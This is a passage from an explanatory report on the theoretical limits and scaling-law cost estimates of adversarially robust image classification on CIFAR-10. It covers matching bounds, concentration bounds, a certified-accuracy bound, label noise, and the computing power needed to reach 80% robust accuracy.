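Suppose there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 horses, and at most 100 of the cats can each be paired with a different horse that is close enough for the pair to have zero cost. Then $C$ is 0.9 and the unavoidable error is 5%, or one mistake per pair among the 2,000 animals. The theorem also guarantees that some classifier achieves this error.

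For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses if the numbering starts at zero. They measured all four million distances between images in the two classes, marked the pairs within reach, and used a standard matching algorithm to find the pairing with the most marked pairs. With an L-infinity budget, the unavoidable error stayed at zero until the budget was about 0.2, more than six times the benchmark's 0.031.

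In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) extended the method to the loss that networks minimise in training. They looked for the probabilities that an ideal classifier should assign. If an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same picture, the probabilities of their correct labels cannot add up to more than 1. With 5,000 training images per class, the lowest possible loss on CIFAR-10 was zero up to an L2 budget of about 4.

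*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) moved from two classes to all ten, where comparing pairs of images is no longer enough. For example, an attacker might be able to alter any two of three images, each from a different class, into the same picture. If no single picture can be reached from all three images, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes is right half the time. If such a picture exists, no classifier's average accuracy on the three can exceed a third.

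Dai and colleagues therefore list every group of images from different classes that could all become the same picture. If $p_v$ is the probability of image $v$ and $q_v$ is the chance that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst permitted change, the optimal robust accuracy is

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

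The full calculation for ten classes takes too much computing power, so the estimate uses groups of up to four images, which can only underestimate the unavoidable error. A separate overestimate was nearly the same at small budgets. At an L2 budget of 3, there were about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the result obtained from pairs.

| Study | Classes | Training images | Budget with no unavoidable error | Benchmark's budget in the same norm |
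|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019 | 2 | 4,000 | L-infinity, up to about 0.2 | 0.031 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 | 2 | 10,000 | L2, up to about 4 | At most 1.74 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | 10 | 50,000 | L2, at 1 and 2 | At most 1.74 |

Every change that the benchmark allows has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an L2 budget of 2 includes them all. The best possible robust accuracy on the 50,000 training images at 8/255 is therefore 100%. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes already implied this.

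Trained networks fall far short of these ceilings, even on training images. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on 1,000 images each of airplanes, birds and ships. At a budget where the unavoidable error was close to zero, the network's error was still about 60%. Larger networks reduced the error slightly at small budgets but not at large ones. Current training may therefore fail to find an ideal classifier for a set of images even when one exists.

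### Why a finite sample gives an optimistic ceiling

A ceiling calculated from a sample is too high on average. Let $L^*$ be the unavoidable error on the whole distribution and $L_n(f)$ the robust error of classifier $f$ on $n$ sampled images. The best classifier for the whole distribution is one of the candidates for the sample, but some other classifier may happen to fit the sample better. Therefore

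$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_f L_n(f)\Big]\ \le\ \min_f\ \mathbb E\big[L_n(f)\big]=L^*.$$

In the one-dimensional example, the true unavoidable error with no attacker is 2.3%. But two sampled numbers are almost never exactly equal, so the matching method finds no conflicts and estimates an error of zero.

In 3,072 dimensions, the method can miss conflicts even at large budgets. Suppose every coordinate has a mean of 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The Bayes error using all the coordinates is only 0.3%. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shrink each mean to about 0.019 in size, which raises the unavoidable error to 15%. At a budget of 0.05, the attacker can remove the whole difference between the classes, and no classifier can do better than chance. But as in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the closest two inputs from different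 classes in a sample of 50,000 would typically be almost 4 apart, so matching would detect no unavoidable error until the budget was nearly 2.

Bhagoji and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. On image datasets, the calculated minimum loss rose as they added images. On artificial normal distributions, where they knew the true minimum loss, the gap between the sample estimate and the true value grew with the number of dimensions. They warn that the ideal classifier for a sample may not generalise to new images.

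Matching would also give a ceiling of 100% for the training images with Yang and colleagues' random labels, which nobody can predict. Many conflicts on CIFAR-10 would have been evidence of a real limit, but the method found none, and we can infer little about new images from that.

### Estimates from concentration

Another group of estimates starts from concentration of measure, which can put even rare errors close to most inputs. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of images, $E$ a set of images that a classifier gets wrong, and $E_\epsilon$ all the images within $\epsilon$ of that set. An attacker can succeed on any image in $E_\epsilon$. If the classifier gets at least a share $\alpha$ of unaltered images wrong, its robust accuracy is at most

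$$1-\min_{E:\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha}\ \mu(E_\epsilon).$$

Researchers call the best possible robust accuracy the intrinsic robustness. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes it as the highest robustness that any imperfect classifier can achieve.

For independent normal values with standard deviation 1 and an L2 budget, the best $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the boundary is 1.64 standard deviations from the centre. With a budget of 1, attacks succeed on every input more than 0.64 standard deviations from the centre in that direction. That is 26% of inputs, so robust accuracy can be at most 74%.

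Photographs do not follow such a simple formula, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate the minimum from a dataset, for both L-infinity and L2 changes. Their method searches for a set that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the images but has as few other images as possible nearby. They proved that the estimate converges to the distribution's true concentration as the amount of data grows.

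A search of this kind may miss the best set, in which case it overestimates how many images lie near the errors and makes the ceiling look too low. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence against reaching 80%, while a high one shows only that concentration is not the obstacle. The result also depends on $\alpha$, because a classifier with fewer errors on unaltered images has a higher ceiling.

The search also ignores labels, so the best $E$ might consist of obvious pictures of ships that no good classifier would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that leading classifiers tend to make errors on images whose labels are uncertain. It therefore restricts the search to sets with high label uncertainty. With fewer sets to choose from, the minimum can only rise, so the ceiling can only fall. The paper concludes that this makes the estimates more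 accurate, but they still apply only to classifiers with an assumed error rate.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, replaced the unknown distribution with a generator that makes images of a chosen class from random numbers. This builds on the smooth generators that Fawzi and colleagues studied, in which moving the list of normally distributed inputs by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. Every list within $\epsilon/L$ of one that produces a misclassified image then produces an image that an attacker can exploit. If the classifier gets a share $\alpha$ of a class wrong, attacks succeed on at least

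$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\epsilon}{L}\Big)$$

of that class. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\epsilon/L$ is 0.5, this is 12.6%, so the ceiling is 87.4%.

This calculation gives a minimum for the attacker's success, so it can set a ceiling on robust accuracy for the generator's images. Whether the ceiling also applies to photographs depends on how well the generator imitates them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used L2 budgets on two common image benchmarks and found ceilings far above the robust accuracy that the best networks had achieved. Their results do not set a limit for CIFAR-10 under the leaderboard's L-infinity rules.

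### Certified accuracy and the 67.49% bound

Only one of these estimates would put 80% out of reach. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) calculates an upper bound of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10. This is below the 73.71% record, but the two figures come from different perturbation budgets and kinds of test.

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers that come with a proof of robustness, while the leaderboard's attack-tested accuracy counts those that known attacks fail to change. For the same network, images and budget,

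$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{attack-tested accuracy}.$$

Certified accuracy can be much lower than true robust accuracy because many proof methods are imprecise. For example, some methods calculate the range of values that each part of a network could take. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $x-x$ is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of $x$ as independent allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, until the method can no longer prove that a robust answer is robust.

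Certified training makes networks easier to check but less accurate. Zhang and Sun note that on CIFAR-10 it typically gives about half the accuracy of ordinary training. They report that the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and they suspected that an unavoidable error explained the slow progress.

They began by estimating the distribution of each class with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every sample image and adds the bumps together. They then spread each class's distribution evenly over all the changes within the budget. At each point, the best answer is the class with the highest density after this spreading. Every input close to a border between two answers counts as an error, because an attacker might push it across. Elsewhere, an input counts as an error only to the extent that the classes still overlap:

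$$\zeta=\int_{B}q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }B}\Big(1-\max_k q(k|x)\Big)q(x)\,dx$$

Here $q$ is the distribution after spreading, $B$ is the region near the borders, and the bound on robust accuracy is $1-\zeta$.

The 67.49% bound is for a budget of 2/255. Zhang and Sun found that the bound falls as the budget grows, so it would be lower at the leaderboard's budget of 8/255. They present it as a limit on certified accuracy, but the formula does not involve proofs and is meant to cover every possible classifier, so it should limit true robust accuracy too.

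This bound is almost certainly too low, although the measured 73.71% does not strictly rule it out, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. If the bound were right, at least 622 of the 7,371 images that survived AutoAttack would therefore have to fail under a change of 2/255 or less. AutoAttack would have missed all of these even though it could make changes four times as large. On the leaderboard, the largest further drop for an adversarially trained network after another attack was 0.13 points, or 13 images.

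Zhang and Sun tested their bound by comparing it with the accuracy of certified networks. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution, their network had a certified accuracy of 84.24%, just below the bound of 85.72%. On CIFAR-10, their certified network reached 60.12%, also below the bound. But certified networks are much less robust than the best adversarially trained ones, so this result is only weak evidence for the CIFAR-10 bound.

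The formula is one source of pessimism. It spreads the distribution before counting the inputs near a border, so it partly applies the budget twice. In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.25, it gives an unavoidable error of 7.5% instead of the true 6.7%. It can also give a positive figure when the true one is zero. If one class is spread evenly from −1 to −0.3 and the other from 0.3 to 1, a classifier that divides them at zero withstands every shift of up to 0.25, but the formula gives an error of 3.2%.

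The density estimate probably matters more. Placing a bump on each sample has the same effect as adding noise to the data. In the one-dimensional example, bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise the apparent Bayes error from 2.3% to 7.9%. With a budget of 0.25, the apparent unavoidable error rises from 6.7% to 14.4%.

Wide bumps make the classes overlap even where real images do not. Narrower bumps would reduce this distortion if there were enough samples, but CIFAR-10 images are so far apart that very narrow bumps would not overlap at all, and the calculation would then give a ceiling near 100%, as matching does. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on bump width, and 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions are far too few to determine the right width.

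### Wrong and disputed labels

Labels can also limit accuracy, because a label may be wrong or people may disagree about what the picture shows. Any classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled picture is marked wrong.

Wrong labels must be rare in the CIFAR-10 test set, because the best ordinary classifier's predictions match 99.5% of the labels. Some of the about 50 mismatches are probably the classifier's errors. There could be somewhat more wrong labels than this suggests if the classifier learned the same labeling mistakes from the training set. Even if all 50 images were impossible to get right, they would lower the best possible robust accuracy by only half a percentage point.

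Disputed labels are much more common. Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10 images, in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images. Most of these images may still be easy to classify. If one person in 20 disagreed with the majority on each of them, a classifier that always gave the majority answer would disagree with a randomly chosen person less than 2% of the time on the whole dataset.

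Zhang and Sun also prove a stricter bound, which counts an input as a failure if there is any uncertainty about its label. Given the disagreements between human labellers in CIFAR-10H, this bound would limit accuracy to below two thirds even without an attacker. That limit cannot apply to the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has one fixed label for each image and on which ordinary classifiers score 99.5%.

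The same comparison casts doubt on their estimate of the ordinary Bayes error, which is between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Even at 3.1%, no classifier could be expected to score more than 96.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement between people therefore seems to overstate how unpredictable CIFAR-10's labels are.

Uncertain labels may matter more under attack, since a small change could move an ambiguous image from one class to another. Counting how many people disagree about unaltered images does not measure this effect.

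### The range that remains

The optimal robust accuracy is at least as high as the true robust accuracy of any existing network. If AutoAttack is as reliable for the record network as it has been for similar ones, the optimum is therefore at least about 73.5%. The proven lower limit is only 32.24%, the share of test images on which the certified network on RobustBench is guaranteed to withstand attack.

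At the other end, no calculation gives a credible ceiling for CIFAR-10 much below the 99.5% that ordinary classifiers reach on unaltered images. The range from about 73.5% to 99.5% includes both 80% and the human estimate of 90.46%. **None of these methods rules out 80%, and none proves that a classifier could reach it on new images.**

The human study gives a more direct hint of a ceiling than the calculations do. If its 727 invalid images reflect a real overlap between classes, the ceiling for a classifier that recognises images as people do is 92.73%. The ceiling would fall below 80% only if more than 2,000 test images could be made unrecognisable within the budget. Most of the additional images would have to be ones that the record network still classified correctly, and the study did not check those.

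## Scaling laws and the cost of reaching 80 per cent

None of the estimates of the best possible classifier rules out 80%, so the present method, adversarial training, might reach it with larger WideResNets, more synthetic images and more computation. Training the record network took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to many smaller training runs, then extend it to larger runs that nobody has tried. Two groups have done this for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both concluded that more computing power alone will not solve the problem, but neither published an estimate of the computing power needed to reach 80%. The constants from the larger study imply that it would take about 5,000 times as much as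 the record run if the synthetic images came from 2024 generators, and about four times as much if the images were perfect.

### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters. They used either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, with one to ten attack steps, and trained each network for 100 or 400 passes through the data. They also added one million synthetic images to the training data for some networks. The whole project took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

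The most expensive runs used about 100 times as much computing power as the cheapest. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 intervals, took the network with the highest AutoAttack score in each, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)}=50.86\times C^{0.01}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computing power multiplies accuracy by only $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise a score of 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computing power, with an exponent of 0.95.

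The best of the 320 networks had a robust accuracy of 60.14%. To reach 80%, accuracy would have to rise by a factor of 1.33, and computing power by a factor of $1.33^{100}$, or about 2.5 trillion. This estimate is very uncertain because the published exponent, 0.01, has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would give a factor of about 180 million, and an exponent of 0.005 would give about $6\times10^{24}$.

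The curve also underestimates what computing power can do. Much of the extra computation went into stronger attacks during training and repeated passes through the same images, and no network was trained on more than a million synthetic images. By then, other researchers had reached 71% with 50 million. Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy grew faster with computing power when they used synthetic images, and they recommended more research on extra data.

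Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% in 2021 for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with one million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues implemented the same recipe from scratch but reached only 59.92%. By their own curve, closing a gap of that size would take more than 300 times as much computing power. Small details of training can therefore matter more than a large increase in scale, and a curve fitted to one group's networks may not describe another's.

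The network has to grow along with the training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes experiments with 1-Lipschitz networks, a different family, trained on synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. At a fixed network size, the gains from more images eventually diminished. A useful scaling law therefore has to treat network size and the number of images as separate variables.

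### Varying size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues did this and also varied the quality of the images. They trained eight WideResNets with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. Their synthetic images came from three generators: the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), PFGM++, which is based on equations from electrostatics, and Discriminator Guidance (DG), which corrects a diffusion model using a network trained to tell its images from real ones.

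A diffusion model makes worse images when it has fewer steps to remove the noise. Bartoldson and colleagues used this to produce poor datasets and measure how much image quality matters.

| Generator | Steps | FID | Training images, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 5, 10, 30 |
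| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |

With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once, so the results measure the value of adding a new image rather than repeating an old one. None of these networks trained on real CIFAR-10 images. The performance measure was the TRADES loss on attacked test images.

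The computing power for a run with $N$ parameters and $D$ images was very close to

$$C\approx 7822\,N D.$$

The corresponding rule for language models is $6ND$. Adversarial training takes more computation partly because of the attack. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of about three forward passes (single runs through the network) for each image. The ten attack steps take the equivalent of 20, because each step also needs a backward pass to find the gradient. Computing the starting output and the TRADES update takes another seven, for a total of 27. The rest of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter.

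### Three ways to fit the results

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the results in three ways. Approach 1 fits a power law to the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of computing power, $C$. It also estimates how to divide that computing power between network size and data. With the worst images, the best network size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of images as $C^{0.27}$, because adding more bad images helped little. With PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, respectively. In their 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents near 0.5 for language models.

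Approach 1 needs a separate fit for each generator, and its power law has no lower limit, so the predicted loss eventually falls to zero. Approach 2 adds a limit and takes image quality into account:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The left-hand term is the loss from having a finite network, and the middle term is the loss from having a finite number of images. The last term would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images from the same generator. The fitted constants were

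$$A=6.69,\quad B=9.89,\quad E=0.48,\quad \alpha=0.24,\quad \beta=0.23,\quad \epsilon=0.16,\quad \zeta=-0.28.$$

Because $\epsilon$ is positive, a worse generator raises the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five main constants to the DG runs, then used three of the EDM datasets to fit $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$. The formula also accurately predicted the losses for the PFGM++ and six-step EDM images, which they had not used in the fit.

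For the record network, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training images and an FID of 1.65, the terms are 0.059 for network size, 0.075 for data and 0.561 for the remaining loss. Only the first two terms shrink with scale, and they shrink slowly. Halving the size term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 20 times as many images. Doing both takes more than 360 times the computing power.

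Approach 2 fitted poorly when the worst images were included. Approach 3 handles them with a more complicated formula:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E+\epsilon\log(1+\text{FID})$$

The constants are $A=6.0$, $B=7000$, $E=0.52$, $Q=0.007$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.22$, $\kappa=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.04$. As the number of images grows, $B/D$ approaches zero but the term beside it remains, so adding images from an imperfect generator eventually stops helping. This happens sooner if the images are worse.

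To turn losses into scores, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the DG runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\times\text{loss}$$

The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The accuracy in this formula is for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives a score about one point higher than AutoAttack.

### Checking the formula against trained networks

Approach 2 can be tested on networks that were not used to fit it. The predictions below come from putting each network's size and number of training images into the published formula, with an FID of 1.65, then converting the resulting loss with the straight line. The image counts include repeats.

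| Network | Parameters | Training images | Predicted accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 267 million | 100 million | 70.8% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (the record) | 366 million | 500 million | 73.6% | 73.71% |

The agreement is good, considering that the record run used almost six times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit. It slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because the predictions are for PGD, an easier attack than AutoAttack, so the networks did about a point better than the formula implies. One likely reason is that all three also trained on real CIFAR-10 images, which Bartoldson and colleagues note could make the data better than its FID suggests. The networks' extra point roughly offsets the gap between the two attacks, so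 the formula happens to give a fair estimate of the AutoAttack score.

### The predicted limit near 90%

With an FID of zero and unlimited scale, the loss in Approach 2 falls to 0.48, which the straight line converts to an accuracy of 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from this that robust accuracy will level off near 90% and that perfect robustness is impossible.

They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end GPUs such as the H100 or MI300. With the published constants, which are rounded, the curve reaches 88.7% at $10^{30}$ operations and never quite reaches 90%. The estimate is best read as the point where the curve has almost flattened, not as the compute needed for a particular score.

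The limit depends on the choice of formula. Approach 3 gives 86.8%, three points lower. When Bartoldson and colleagues refitted Approach 2 to include some small networks they had left out, $E$ rose to 0.49, which corresponds to a limit of 89.0%. All of these limits are above 80%, but they assume perfect data.

### The cost of 80%

Bartoldson and colleagues do not give a cost for 80%, so the figures below are calculations from their published constants and not their own results. They do list the loss that each approach predicts for $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times the record run. The straight line gives the accuracies:

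| Approach | Loss, FID 1.76 | Accuracy | Loss, FID 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 88.3% | – | – |
| 2 | 0.61 | 80.0% | 0.53 | 86.0% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 78.5% | 0.56 | 83.8% |

The three approaches differ by almost ten points on this question, although Bartoldson and colleagues describe their conclusions as similar. Approach 1 is by far the most optimistic because it sets no lower limit on the loss. Its predicted loss of 0.50 is already below 0.56, the lowest that Approach 2 allows even with infinite resources. A power law without a limit can fit well over a short range and still be badly wrong far outside it, so the other two approaches are more believable here.

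An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a loss of 0.610. In Approach 2 with an FID of 1.65, 0.561 of that loss cannot be removed, which leaves 0.049 for the terms that depend on network size and data. When the budget is divided between them in the best way, their sum is

$$14.2\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{-0.117}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.049 gives a cost of about $7\times10^{24}$ operations. The best network for that budget would have 15 billion parameters and train on 58 billion images. Better images would lower the cost enormously:

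| FID | Limit with unlimited scale | Operations for 80% | Multiple of the record run | Parameters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 83.7% | $7\times10^{24}$ | 4,800 | 15 billion | 58 billion |
| 1.0 | 85.5% | $3\times10^{23}$ | 210 | 2.8 billion | 14 billion |
| 0.5 | 87.4% | $4\times10^{22}$ | 27 | 860 million | 5.8 billion |
| 0 | 89.8% | $6\times10^{21}$ | 4 | 260 million | 2.8 billion |

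With perfect training images, the network could be smaller than the record holder, but it would need far more data. Improving the generator from an FID of 1.65 to 1.0 reduces the computing power needed by more than 95 per cent, a larger reduction than any plausible change in network size could achieve.

The training run in the top row would be expensive but feasible. At the speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume for their 3,000-year estimate, $7\times10^{24}$ operations would take the same 25,000 GPUs about a week, though real training runs are slower. This is about 170 times the number of operations they estimate for training Llama 7B, an early language model from Meta. Few academic groups could pay for this, and the expense would be hard to justify for classifying images of 32 by 32 pixels.

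The computing power required rises steeply near the limit. With an FID of 1.65, reaching 75% robustness would take about three times the computing power of the record run, and 78% about 120 times. Going from 80% to 82% would multiply the requirement by 750.

### How much the estimate could move

The target is so close to the limit that small changes in the constants greatly change the compute needed to reach it. $E$ is published as 0.48, so its fitted value could be from 0.475 to 0.485. Over that range alone, the compute needed at an FID of 1.65 varies from $3\times10^{24}$ to $2\times10^{25}$. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are also rounded in the least or most favourable direction, the range widens to $7\times10^{23}$ to $10^{26}$.

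The refitted version of Approach 2 gives $5\times10^{24}$ operations at an FID of 1.65 and $8\times10^{21}$ at an FID of zero, so leaving out the small networks made little difference. The choice of attack matters more. If AutoAttack scores are a point below the PGD scores that the line predicts, the PGD target becomes 81%, and the compute needed at an FID of 1.65 rises to about $10^{26}$ operations. The three networks in the earlier check suggest this correction may be unnecessary.

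For training images with an FID of 1.65, Approach 3's published constants give a limit of 78.7%, so no amount of computing power would reach 80%. But those constants give a loss of about 0.65 at $10^{25}$ operations for PFGM++, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues list 0.63. Rounding probably explains the difference, and without it the limit would be close to 80%. Either way, Approach 3 implies that a classifier trained on images of this quality could at best barely reach 80%. With perfect images, it predicts that reaching 80% would take about $5\times10^{22}$ operations, 35 times as many as the record run used.

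### Reasons for caution

All these calculations extend the formulas far beyond the data. The largest run in the main fit used about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, and reaching 80% with an FID of 1.65 would take almost 28,000 times as many, even with the most compute-efficient option. The lowest loss that Approach 2 gives for any run in the fit is about 0.73, well above the 0.61 needed. The compute required depends largely on where the loss stops falling, and the data contain little direct evidence about that.

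The conversion from loss to accuracy has a similar problem. The straight line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and would exceed 100% at lower losses, so the true curve must bend away from it somewhere. Label smoothing makes it hard to know where. With the usual form of label smoothing, at the setting Bartoldson and colleagues used, a network learns to give the correct class a probability of 91% instead of 100%. A network that did this on every image, attacked or not, would have perfect accuracy and a loss of 0.09. If the true curve bends gradually towards that point, a loss of 0.61 could mean a robust accuracy somewhat below 80%.

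The constants also describe only WideResNets trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record by 1.26 points, if its score is right. Under Approach 2, a WideResNet near the record would need about three times the computing power to improve by the same amount. If a better architecture raised the whole curve by even this modest amount, the computing power needed to reach 80% at an FID of 1.65 would fall by a factor of more than ten, from $7\times10^{24}$ to about $6\times10^{23}$. The law's estimate therefore applies only if methods stay the same.

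FID may be the weakest part of the calculation, because a low score does not show that the synthetic images contain anything new. A generator that copied the 50,000 training images would have an FID of zero measured against them, but a network would learn nothing from the copies that it could not learn from the originals. The estimate in the bottom row of the cost table relies on having 2.8 billion different images that could all have come from the real CIFAR-10 distribution.

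Nobody has a source of that many perfect images. Generators can produce billions of images, but these are imperfect. The 80 Million Tiny Images collection is about 35 times too small, even if every picture in it were suitable. According to Approach 2, a network of unlimited size trained once on each of 80 million perfect images would reach only 78.5%. Repeating the images might help, but the formula does not cover repetition.

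### The record of forecasts

People have also tried to forecast robust accuracy directly. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best results on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, as of the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

Forecasters expected a substantial rise from 65.87% in 2020 to 70.4% in June 2022, but the actual figure was 66.6%, a gain of less than one percentage point. No network on the leaderboard passed 70.4% until Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in early 2023.

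Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, CIFAR-10. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed the next year's results for MATH and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and found that the Hypermind forecasters had again underestimated progress on MMLU. Their overestimate on CIFAR-10 therefore did not come from a general tendency to expect too much from machine learning.

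The Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019) covers a harder target, robustness to attackers who are not confined to a small pixel budget. In August 2025, the median answer from 78 forecasters was 21 September 2026. Many of the predictions were probably out of date, because the forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 18 August 2024, which had already passed. Even the much narrower 8/255 problem on CIFAR-10 remains unsolved.

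Simple extrapolation has been no more accurate. The best score rose by about seven points between June 2022 and the record in 2024. At that pace, it would have reached about 81% by mid-2026, but as of April 2026 the record had not changed. The scaling law is a possible reason. The record run scored three points higher than Wang and colleagues' network and used about seven times as much computing power. Using Approach 2, gaining another three points with images of the same quality is estimated to take about 20 times the computing power of the record run.
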